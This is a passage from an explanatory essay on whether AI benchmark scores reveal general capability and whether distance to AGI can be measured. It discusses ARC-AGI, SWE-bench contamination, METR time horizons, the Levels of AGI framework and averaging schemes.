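In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first principal component of the data behind the index explained about half the variation. That is far below Krakauer's 90%, and a likely reason is that the benchmarks were much more varied, covering video, computer games and operating a computer.

A second component was of borderline statistical significance. Models scored high on it if they were good at carrying out tasks on a computer but comparatively bad at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all Claude models. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that Claude models were still better at software than their overall scores predicted, though the gap in mathematics may be closing.

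Epoch's analysis describes two worlds that would produce similar scores. In the "deep" world, one ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and developers can only raise that ability. In the "contingent" world, many abilities each take separate work, but developers improve all of them because customers want them all. Claudiness is slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on programming and its models didn't become exceptional at mathematics as a result.

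In the deep world, a breakthrough in mathematics also improves the other abilities. In the contingent world, developers have to work separately for every improvement on every benchmark. They might still get to general AI, but a record in mathematics would be little evidence of how much work remained.

### Common causes and common trends

Newer models are better than older ones at nearly everything, which can produce a strong correlation by itself. Suppose two companies each release one model a year:

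| | Company A, maths | Company A, coding | Company B, maths | Company B, coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 30 |
| Year 2 | 60 | 50 | 50 | 60 |
| Year 3 | 90 | 80 | 80 | 90 |

Within each year, the model that is better at mathematics is worse at coding. Yet across all six models, the correlation between mathematics and coding scores is 0.92, and the first principal component explains 96% of the variation. This positive correlation comes entirely from the models' general improvement over time.

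Krakauer tested for this by fitting a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and keeping only each model's distance above or below the line. In the invented example, this would drop the correlation from 0.92 to −1. In his data, the correlations all stayed positive, with an average of 0.71, and the first component's share of the variance fell only from 90% to 77%. A model that scored above the line on one benchmark tended to do so on the others too. This is the best evidence in these studies that the correlations reflect more than a shared trend, although it comes from 19 models.

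Other explanations are still possible after this test. Models released in the same month can differ greatly in size and cost. Ilić and Gignac found that the number of weights accounted for about a quarter of the differences between models in the general factor. Size raises scores on many tests, but perhaps only because a larger network has room for more separate skills. Companies also train their models on much of the same internet text, so a model that learns more from it will do better on many tests at once.

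Developers also aim at the same benchmarks. A company with a large budget can buy specialised training data for mathematics, coding and medicine, and its model will then be ahead in all three, even if getting better at one doesn't improve the others.

Correlations are still useful for prediction. At a correlation of 0.73, a model that scores one standard deviation above average on one test is expected to score 0.73 standard deviations above average on the other. That is a reasonable guess about a new model when we know nothing else about it, but a much worse one if we know that the developer spent the past year training the model for the first test.

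The prediction also applies only to tests like the ones in the sample, which are mostly short tasks that a computer can score. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Epoch gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles, and that the models weren't ready to take over this work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, then tested newer models, including the two at the top of the index, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. An employer therefore can't tell from a record score on the index whether a model can do the job. These results don't show that the abilities are unrelated, because the newest models may still have done these jobs better than their predecessors.

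### Why chess engines are missing

These studies include only systems built to respond to almost any text, so their correlations are not evidence about systems built for a single task. None of the samples contains a chess engine, for example. An engine can't read a question about law, and Epoch requires scores on at least four benchmarks to include a model in its index.

Adding specialist machines would change the correlations between abilities. If Chinook, Deep Blue and Watson each took tests of draughts, chess and quiz questions, and scored 1 on their own game and 0 on the other two, every pair of tests would correlate at −0.5, so a high score on one test would predict low scores on the others.

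The positive correlations among language models therefore don't make Deep Blue's win evidence about other abilities. They can support inferring a language model's ability in law from its success in mathematics, though that inference also depends on how the developer achieved the success.

### An experiment that would help

Epoch's analysis suggests looking for an unusual benchmark that no developer has prepared for, and checking whether scores on it correlate with general capability. But outsiders don't know what was in the training data, so they can't be sure what is unusual for a model. People also tend to notice new benchmarks when the best models do badly on them, so a sample of famous benchmarks would be misleading. Even a strong correlation could come from differences in model size.

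A more decisive test would change one ability on purpose. Researchers could randomly assign identical copies of a model to extra training in one subject each, such as chemistry, contract law or event planning. For comparison, some copies would get the same amount of extra training on ordinary text. Researchers would then test every copy privately in all of these subjects and in others that no copy had received extra training in. Since the copies would have the same age, size and original training data, none of these could explain a difference in their scores.

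If one capacity were behind all the abilities, copies trained in chemistry would get better at contract law too, perhaps nearly as much as the copies that had studied it. If the abilities were separate, each copy would improve mainly at its own subject. The small transfer experiments with mathematics roughly followed this design and had mixed results. Only a few companies could afford to run such an experiment with a leading model, and none appears to have published one.

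## Whether high scores show learning ability or prepared skill

An AI system can do well on a test because it learns quickly or because its developers prepared it for that kind of test, and the score alone is not enough to tell which. A system that learns quickly should also cope with the next unfamiliar task, while one that was prepared may be useless at it. Disagreements about what a record score shows are often about whether the system learned quickly or was prepared.

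### How developers buy skill

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, based his definition of intelligence on the distinction between skill and the ability to learn. He argued that developers can raise a system's skill at a task to almost any level without making the system better at learning. They can build in knowledge, as IBM did with Deep Blue's thousands of chess features, or supply enormous amounts of training data.

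To show how far data alone can go, he describes a program that stores every situation it has encountered along with a good response. In a new situation, it finds the most similar stored one and copies that situation's response. With enough stored situations, it could play any video game well, because developers can generate as many situations as they like by running the game. But more data about one game would never help it learn another.

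OpenAI's program for the game *Dota 2* was less crude than that, but it had practised for the equivalent of 45,000 years by the time it beat top players. Within days of the public being able to play against it, people who weren't champions found ways to beat it reliably. It could also play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 of the more than 100 characters.

Chollet thinks this explains the AI effect. A person who plays chess well had to learn it, whereas Deep Blue's engineers did most of that work for the machine. He concludes that skill at a task can't demonstrate intelligence unless the task is to learn a wide range of new skills.

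### Skill-acquisition efficiency

He therefore defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, which is how much new skill a system gains from a given amount of built-in knowledge and experience. Leaving out several details, the efficiency of a system that has learned a task to a given level is

efficiency = difficulty of generalisation / (built-in knowledge + experience)

and its intelligence is the average over a chosen range of tasks, with more weight on the more valuable ones.

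Chollet measures all three quantities against the length of the shortest program that could do the task. Built-in knowledge is the share of that program the system effectively has before it starts learning. Experience is the relevant information it receives while learning. Information it has already absorbed doesn't count, but if it has to see the same thing five times before absorbing it, all five count. Difficulty of generalisation is high when a program that handles all the practice material would still need many additions to pass the test.

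Suppose two invented systems learn a new card game and then play equally well:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Games played before the test | 50 | 50,000 |
| Test score | 80% | 80% |
| Built-in knowledge | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Experience | 0.3 | 3.9 |
| Difficulty of generalisation | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Efficiency | 1.5 | 0.05 |

System B has seen so many games that few positions in the test are new to it, so its difficulty of generalisation is also lower. By this measure, system A is 30 times as efficient as system B. If both had to learn a different game from 50 practice rounds, system A would probably learn it better.

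Nobody can calculate the measure exactly, because no procedure can find the shortest program for every task. It is especially hard to apply to a language model, because nobody knows how much of the solution to a new puzzle was already in 30 trillion tokens of training text.

Efficiency may also not be the right thing to measure. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a paper written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that everything people mean by the word reduces to it. A machine that needed a thousand times as much practice as a person, but could eventually learn almost any job, would score badly on Chollet's measure. It would still meet the definition of general AI used here and put many people out of work.

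### A test with public answers

A model can score well on a test because it has already seen the answers. SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released in 2024, became a standard test of programming ability. It contains 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives the code and a description of the problem and has to write a fix, which automatic tests check. The projects and the fixes written by human programmers are public.

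OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4%. In 35.5%, the tests were so narrow that they rejected correct fixes. One set of tests required a function named `get_annotation`, although the problem description never mentioned it. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description hadn't requested, and the other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

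That makes about 82 faulty problems, or 16.4% of the full 500. A model that had never seen the answers would therefore be unlikely to score much above 84%. The record at the time was 80.9%.

But the models had seen some of the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning on one of them, it mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the description didn't mention, and roughly which version of the software had introduced it. OpenAI then had another model try to get several leading models to reveal what they remembered. Given only a problem's ID number, Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the description and the exact fix, including the line numbers.

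The faulty tests lower scores and the leaked answers raise them, so nobody can tell how good a model is by adjusting its score in one direction. OpenAI stopped reporting results on the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. The best score there rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI has since audited that benchmark too.

### A puzzle with two rules

In 2019, Chollet published a test designed so that developers couldn't prepare for it. Each puzzle in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1, has a few pairs of coloured grids, usually three. The solver has to work out the rule that transforms the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, and the organisers keep the puzzles for official scoring private. Solvers need only the sort of knowledge that children have by about age four, such as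 what an object is and how to count.

Here is an invented puzzle in which each grid is a single row:

| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | red, red, blue, red, red | blue |
| Example 2 | green, yellow, green | yellow |
| Test | yellow, red, red, red, red | ? |

In both examples, the output is the colour in the middle and also the rarest colour. Most people would notice the first pattern and answer red, but a solver who used the second would answer yellow. If the test row had been red, red, green, red, red, both rules would have given green, and the answer wouldn't have shown which one the solver was using.

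Melanie Mitchell's group found something very similar. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave models 480 puzzles from ConceptARC, a simpler set that tests concepts such as "inside and outside", and asked for both the rule and the answer. When the intended rule was to pick the middle colour, Claude Sonnet 4 gave the correct answer but proposed a different rule, which was to find the values that appeared least often, sort them and take the second smallest.

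OpenAI's o3 got 75.6% of the answers right, compared with 73% for people in an earlier study. But about 27% of o3's correct answers came with a rule that was wrong or that the designers hadn't intended, compared with about 7% of people's. The models received the colours as numbers and sometimes used those numbers as if they meant something. In a puzzle where the rule was to remove the top and bottom objects, Gemini 2.5 Pro sorted the shapes by size and then by colour number.

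The comparison with people isn't perfect. People saw pictures, and they might also have found odd numerical patterns if they had seen only numbers. The researchers also couldn't classify about 19% of the rules that people gave with correct answers. When shown pictures, o3 stated the intended rule for 40% of the puzzles but produced the right grid for only 29.2%, so scores can understate a model's understanding as well as overstate it.

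Testing the same rule many times can expose shortcuts. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) introduces 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each. The best model tested, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the grids right, but every model got all ten right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles.

Qwen would have got all ten grids right on about 63% of the puzzles if it had either fully worked out each rule or missed it completely, and on about 1% (0.635 to the tenth power) if it had an independent 63.5% chance on every grid. The actual share is in between, so the model probably had a reliable rule for some puzzles and a partial one for many others, though it may also have made mistakes copying out large grids.

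Mondorf and colleagues also found that the models' internal activity was similar for puzzles that involved the same operation, such as moving or recolouring objects, even if the rules were otherwise quite different. This is some evidence of real abstraction, but they tested only models that anyone can download, which are much weaker than Astra.

### Three versions of ARC-AGI

For five years, language models grew enormously but still did badly on ARC-AGI-1. The winner of a 2020 competition reached about 20% by trying combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024, the best competition entry scored 53.5%, using a network that adjusted its weights to each puzzle's examples before answering. At the end of that year, an early version of the reasoning model o3 scored 88%.

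ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with the same format but more complicated rules, which often involve several steps. People need about five minutes for a typical puzzle, compared with 30 seconds for the first version. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that at least two untrained people solved each puzzle.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can take a few actions, but gets no instructions or stated goal. The player has to explore, work out how the game behaves and what counts as winning, and then win. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

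The scoring also changed. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the score for a level is

(human actions / AI actions)²

up to a maximum of 1. If a person needs 10 actions and a model needs 20, the model gets 25%, and if it needs 100, it gets 1%. This heavily penalises a system that wins by trying everything.

| Test | Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
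| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | Leading models | 3.0% |
| | November 2025 | NVARC, the competition winner | 24% |
| | Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 31% |
| | Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with extra software from the company Poetiq | 54% |
| | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the highest score reported at launch | 0.37% |
| | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
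| | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7% |
| | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

The ARC-AGI-2 tests used different budgets and not always the same set of puzzles, but an increase in scores from 3% to 90% in 14 months is too large for these differences to explain.

People don't score 100% on ARC-AGI-3 either, although at least some of them solved every game. Alberto writes in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that humans reliably score above 90%. But in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI estimates from the official logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

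### What the two harnesses measure

A harness is the software around a model that gives it memory, tools and turns during a test. OpenAI found in July 2026 that the official ARC-AGI-3 harness deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to figure out the game again each turn. Once the record of the game passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

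OpenAI reran the public games with two settings it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning from turn to turn, and the other, called compaction, summarises old material so the model doesn't lose it. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much text.

Chollet rules out software built for the benchmark but allows general settings available to every customer. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* took this as a concession that the official score had put OpenAI at a disadvantage. Excluding custom software makes sense because, with a hand-made harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game the harness's builders knew and 0% on one they didn't.

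ARC Prize, the organisation behind the tests, now reports results from two setups. With its Standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it writes down. The Provider Adapter keeps the hidden reasoning and uses compaction. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize gives scores for both setups at several levels of reasoning effort. Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter at the lowest level, compared with 62.7% with the Standard harness at the highest.

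The 62.7% is the right figure to compare with the 7.8% and 30.2% of earlier models. Many reports instead compare Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which mixes results from the two harnesses. TNW admitted in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own coverage had done this.

The 99.9% score seems more useful for judging what Astra can learn. The people who set the human baseline didn't forget their reasoning after every move, and a model that does, and has to rely on notes, is at a disadvantage that has little to do with learning. ARC Prize still thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness. It may be right, since deciding what to write down is a useful skill in any long job, but plenty of intelligent people would do badly at it.

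### Whether developers trained for the tests

The case for taking Astra's result at face value is fairly strong. Its score comes from games that ARC Prize had not published. The designers also checked that the games differed from one another, and considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions. With the adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines could win.

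However, this measure of efficiency is much narrower than the one Chollet proposed in 2019. It counts moves in the game but not the thinking between them, so a model can consider thousands of moves before making one without lowering its score. It also leaves out what the model learned in training, which Chollet's formula would put in the denominator. People also brought a lifetime of experience, often including video games they played as children, but they had read far less text than the model.

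The organisers believe that training explains part of the success on the first two versions. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how developers could ask a model to invent millions of similar puzzles and solve them, check the solutions automatically, and train the model on the reasoning that succeeded. The private puzzles would then be new, but not very different from ones the model has practised. As evidence, the paper notes that Gemini 3 correctly matched numbers to colours in its reasoning ("Green (3)"), although the prompt hadn't mentioned ARC or its colour code.

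Beger and colleagues replaced the numbers with symbols such as ! and @, which doesn't change the puzzles themselves. GPT-5.2's average score over two runs fell from 79% to 65% on ARC-AGI-1, and from 23% to 15% on ARC-AGI-2. The experiment was preliminary, and the symbols may be harder for a model to read. But the drop is what we'd expect if the model had practised on the usual format. The model kept most of its score, so familiarity with the numbers can't fully explain its performance.

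Some very small networks have done surprisingly well on ARC-AGI-1. One with 7 million weights scored 45%, and CompressARC, with only 76,000, scored 20% without any training before it saw the puzzle. By Chollet's measure, CompressARC is impressively efficient because it starts with little built-in knowledge and learns from a few examples, but it isn't a general intelligence. A system can learn efficiently within one format without being able to learn much else.

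The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports results from Witness, a private collection of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning that can help show how far the skill extends beyond ARC-AGI-3. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 by much less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. In a game with common mechanics, it wrote out the hidden rules before making a move. When a game combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thinks these results are consistent with training on similar games, though he can't tell what data Anthropic used.

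Suppose someone gives a near-perfect score on unfamiliar games a probability of 0.5 if a model is a good general learner, and 0.05 if it isn't. The score would have a likelihood ratio of 10. If this person then learned how developers can train for such games, they might raise the 0.05 to 0.25, and the ratio would fall to 2. The score would still be evidence of general learning ability, but it would raise a 50% estimate to 67% instead of 91%.

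Training for the test also doesn't rule out learning during it. Chollet's look-up program could not have scored 99.9% on these games, because it can't work out a rule it hasn't stored. If OpenAI did train Astra on millions of little games, Astra probably acquired skill at discovering how little games work, which is a form of learning ability and far broader than skill at chess. But every game in ARC-AGI-3 has fixed rules, a definite goal and no chance events, which is true of few jobs.

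Chollet and colleagues argue that models reason well only in subjects where they have a lot of knowledge and a reliable way to check answers, and that human reasoning isn't limited by knowledge in the same way. This overstates human ability, since few people could reason about contract law without having learned any. Results on professional work would help test their claim. OpenAI has a test of such work, GDPval, graded by human experts, but EconoTimes (2026) reports that the company gave no GDPval score for Astra.

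## Whether the remaining distance can be measured

Most measures of AI have no value that would count as general AI. People conclude from rising scores that the gap to general AI is shrinking, but they need such a value to support that conclusion. Similarly, a thermometer can show that water is getting hotter, but not how far it is from boiling unless the boiling point is known. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, for example, rose from 150 for GPT-5 to 162 for Claude Fable 5 ten months later, and no value on it stands for general AI.

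Knowing what would count as general AI isn't quite enough to measure the remaining distance. If a machine is 57% of the way there, it matters a lot whether the other 43% is more of the same or includes something nobody knows how to build.

### Levels of AGI

In *Position*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) proposed "Levels of AGI", a framework that rates a system's performance separately from the range of tasks it can do. They compare each system with people who have the relevant skill, so they would judge its written English only against adults who are literate and fluent in English.

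| Level | Standard | Narrow systems | General systems in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | At least as good as an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent | At least the median skilled adult | Siri, Watson | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
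| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | None |

Stockfish is at the top of the narrow column and ChatGPT is at the bottom of the general one. Getting better at chess would not move Stockfish into the general column, which seems right for a chess engine. Some of the other placements are odd. Watson is rated only competent despite its *Jeopardy!* win, and calculator software is at level 0, "No AI", although it outperforms everyone at arithmetic. Morris and colleagues call the placements approximate.

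A general system qualifies for a level by performing at that level on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. Morris and colleagues decline to say what share of tasks counts as "most", except that it will be very high and probably not 100%. Scientific American pointed out that they also don't specify the tasks or how to set the human comparison. Morris told the magazine that finding the right tasks was still an active area of research.

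A system's rating depends on the missing number, the share of tasks it must perform at a given level. Suppose a system is Expert on 90 tasks out of 100, Competent on five and Emerging on the last five. If the required share is 90%, it is an Expert AGI. At 95% it is a Competent AGI, and at 98% it is an Emerging AGI, the same level as ChatGPT in 2023.

Morris and colleagues don't fix a list of tasks because nobody can list everything a general intelligence could do. They want a "living benchmark" that testers keep adding to. To show that a system isn't general, testers only have to find things that people can typically do and it can't. If they keep looking and find only very obscure failures, they can treat the system as general for practical purposes.

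The levels are a sensible way to recognise general AI once it exists, but they give a poor estimate of how far away it is. They are only ranks, and nobody knows whether the step from Emerging to Competent is longer or shorter than the next one.

### Ten human abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposes a scale from 0% to 100%. Its 33 authors include the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus, who agree on little else about language models. The 100% mark represents a well-educated adult, and a system counts as AGI if its thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as that adult's.

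Their list of ten abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from a century of statistical work on mental tests. Most modern intelligence tests follow this theory. Each ability is worth 10 points.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
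| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still gave scores for only these two models.

The 30-point gain took 29 months, but it was too uneven across abilities to trust a straight-line projection from the two totals, which would reach 100 in early 2029. A third of the gain came from vision and hearing, which GPT-4 had lacked. GPT-5 did no better than GPT-4 at storing memories, retrieving them or working quickly, and those three abilities account for 23 of the 43 missing points.

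The zero for storing memories matches critics' complaint that models don't learn on the job. The tasks include recalling a grocery list from earlier in the day and sticking to a format the user asked for that week. A chatbot that saves notes could pass some of these, so a later model's score may depend on whether the testers count the notes as part of the model.

No ability can earn more than 10 points, so superhuman results add very little to the score, which is a strength in a measure of breadth. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics, so a later model that proved the Riemann hypothesis would score no higher for it. Deep Blue would get about zero, and a pocket calculator might get a point for fast arithmetic.

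A more serious problem is that psychologists developed the theory to explain differences between people. A test that every adult passes can't tell adults apart, so intelligence tests tend to leave out abilities that nearly everyone has, which machines may lack. Hendrycks and colleagues include some very easy questions, such as what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete, but a machine could still score 100% and lack an ability that nobody thought to test in people. The researchers also say that the score does not directly predict how much work machines could automate.

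### How averaging decides the verdict

Adding up ten equally weighted scores amounts to taking their arithmetic mean, which lets a strength in one ability make up for a weakness in another. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that a system with no long-term memory isn't general, however good it is at mathematics. He replaces the arithmetic mean with a family of averages called power means. For scores *s*₁ to *s*ₙ,

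*M*ₚ = ((*s*₁ᵖ + *s*₂ᵖ + … + *s*ₙᵖ) / *n*)^(1/*p*)

With *p* = 1 this is the arithmetic mean, and with *p* = −1 it is the harmonic mean. As *p* approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, the *n*th root of the product of all *n* scores. Lowering *p* gives the weakest scores more weight, and as *p* approaches −∞ only the lowest score counts.

Suppose system A scores 80 on nine abilities and 5 on the tenth, while system B scores 60 on all ten:

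| | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 72.5 | 61 | 32 |
| System B | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| A, with one strong ability raised from 80 to 95 | 74 | 62 | 32 |
| A, with the weak ability raised from 5 to 20 | 74 | 70 | 62 |

System A is well ahead of System B by the arithmetic mean, about level by the geometric mean, and far behind by the harmonic mean. The choice of average also determines what counts as progress. By the arithmetic mean, A's developers gain as much from improving something it already does well as from fixing its worst weakness. By the harmonic mean, the first improvement adds almost nothing to the score, while the second nearly doubles it.

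Fourati applied these averages to the scores from Hendrycks and colleagues. His preferred measure is the average of *M*ₚ over all values of *p* from −1 to 1.

| | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 27 | 58 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 16 |
| Harmonic mean | 0 | 0 |
| Fourati's measure | 7 | 24 |

(His arithmetic mean for GPT-5 is a point higher than the original.)

GPT-5's overall score of 16 depends on how Fourati handles zeros. A geometric mean multiplies the scores together, so GPT-5's zero for storing memories makes its true mean zero. Fourati replaces each zero with a tiny constant to keep the formula working. A constant a thousand times smaller would have given 8.

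He also imagines a future model that is identical to GPT-5 except that it scores 30 out of 100 for storing memories instead of zero. The arithmetic mean would rise by three points, but the geometric mean would rise from 16 to about 55. Someone who tracked the geometric mean would see almost no change for years, then a very large jump when one ability got modestly better.

Fourati thinks 24% is more realistic than 58%, partly because GPT-5 scored between about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2. This is weak support, since there's no reason for percentages on such different tests to match. Claude Opus 5 scored 90% on the same puzzles a year later, but it was not 90% of the way to general AI.

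The choice of tests may matter even more than the choice of average. When Fourati applied his measure to 17 ordinary benchmarks, Gemini 3 Pro scored 67, close to its arithmetic mean of 72. None of those benchmarks tested whether a model could keep learning. Fourati warns that no percentage can represent progress toward AGI unless the tests cover every essential ability.

Whether a strict average is fair depends on what people want the system for. A zero for Drexler's brilliant expert who can't form new memories would be an absurd measure of his usefulness, but he couldn't learn a new job. If general AI has to be able to learn, a system that retains nothing should fail, whatever its other scores.

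### Profiles without a total

In 2026, Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a cognitive framework that has no total score, so there is no need to choose which average to use. They list ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

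Researchers would give a system private tasks for each of ten faculties, and give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a representative sample of adults who had finished secondary school. The results would show what percentage of people the system outperforms at each faculty. A narrow system that was superhuman at one faculty would still need to improve at the other nine.

One milestone Burnell and colleagues describe is a system that scores above the human median on all ten faculties. People's scores on different mental tests correlate at about 0.5. If scores on the ten faculties did too, and followed bell curves, only about one person in eleven would be above the median on every one. They regard a score below the median on any faculty as a sign of significant cognitive weakness, so by their standard most people would have at least one such weakness.

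Percentiles also distort distance. Suppose nearly everyone scores between 70 and 80 on a memory test. A system that improved from 10 to 65 would still be at the bottom of the human range, but another 15 points would put it above almost everyone. If the first gain took years, the system's profile would show no progress during that time and then a sudden jump.

Burnell and colleagues published profiles only for hypothetical systems. They think existing tests leave large gaps in coverage of learning, metacognition, attention and social cognition. If general AI has to be able to learn, the gap in learning tests is the most important to fill.

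### Time horizons

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures how long a task a model can complete. It gets skilled people to do tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. It then runs models on the same tasks and fits a curve of this form:

expected success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)ᵏ)

Here *t* is how long the task takes a person, and *k* determines how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon *h* is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

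A model with a ten-hour horizon can't be relied on to finish a day's work. With a *k* of 1, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple, it should succeed at 50% of ten-hour tasks, 80% of tasks that take two and a half hours, and 99% of tasks that take six minutes.

| Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (early 2025) | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3 hours 34 minutes |
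| Claude Opus 4.5 (late 2025) | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (tested March 2026) | At least 16 hours |

The first four values come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026. In that edition, the horizon had doubled about every 89 days since 2024 and about every 196 days since 2019. In March, METR corrected its method, which cut the values for recent models by up to 20%, or about a month of progress at the recent rate. In May, the UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* put the doubling time at 4.2 months for the stricter 80% horizon.

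The measure then reached its limit, because few of METR's tasks take people much longer than a working day. When a model can do nearly all of them, its estimated horizon depends on a handful of the hardest. METR said in May 2026 that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. As of the beginning of September, it does not appear to have published a horizon for Claude Opus 5, which came out in July.

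Longer tasks would allow longer horizons to be measured, but they would not establish how long a horizon general AI requires. At one doubling every four months, a horizon of 16 hours would reach a working month (about 167 hours) in 14 months and a working year (2,000 hours) in 28. There is little reason to treat either as the point where general AI begins, because some year-long jobs are a long series of short tasks, while others require someone to spend most of the year learning how a particular business works.

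The horizon also leaves out much ordinary work. METR's tasks have clear goals and mostly automatic scoring, and they rarely involve other people. The people METR times are usually new to the project. In one check, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers to fix problems in some software, so a "four-hour task" might take an experienced employee less than an hour. Horizons also differ greatly between kinds of work. In 2025, METR estimated that they were roughly 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software and reasoning tasks.

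A long horizon doesn't imply generality either. Working out the structure of one protein in a laboratory can take a person months or years, and AlphaFold can often predict it in minutes, so AlphaFold has a horizon of years on that single task. Working out a model's horizon from one famous proof also requires knowing how many comparable problems the model failed to solve.

### Asking researchers how far they have come

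From about 2012, before there were any broad systems to test, Robin Hanson asked around a dozen AI researchers he met how far their own subfield had come in the past 20 years, as a share of the distance to human-level ability. Most said 5% to 10%, and nearly all of them had seen no acceleration. At that rate, the full distance would take 200 to 400 years.

The question was clever because people know their own subfield better than they know AI as a whole. But the sample was small and informal, and the answers required knowledge that nobody had. A researcher who had spent 20 years getting computers to parse sentences could say how much the programs had improved but not how much was left to do, because nobody had built a machine with human-level language and found out what it took.

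The extrapolation also assumed that each subfield would have to advance separately, at its own pace. Language models later improved translation, summarising and question answering all at once.

### Goertzel's argument about missing parts

Goertzel has a more basic reason to doubt that anyone can measure partial progress. He thinks general intelligence depends on "cognitive synergy", in which components such as memory, perception and planning help one another with problems that none could solve alone. A system with most of the components might therefore perform badly until its builders added the rest. Until then, a narrow program built for the chosen test could easily beat it.

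A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose a job has ten steps, each handled by a different component, and the job fails if any step fails. If each component works half the time, the system completes the job about once in a thousand attempts. At 80% reliability it succeeds 11% of the time, and at 95% it succeeds 60% of the time. The builders could do most of the work on the components while the score stayed near zero. (The geometric mean makes a similar assumption, since it also multiplies the scores together.)

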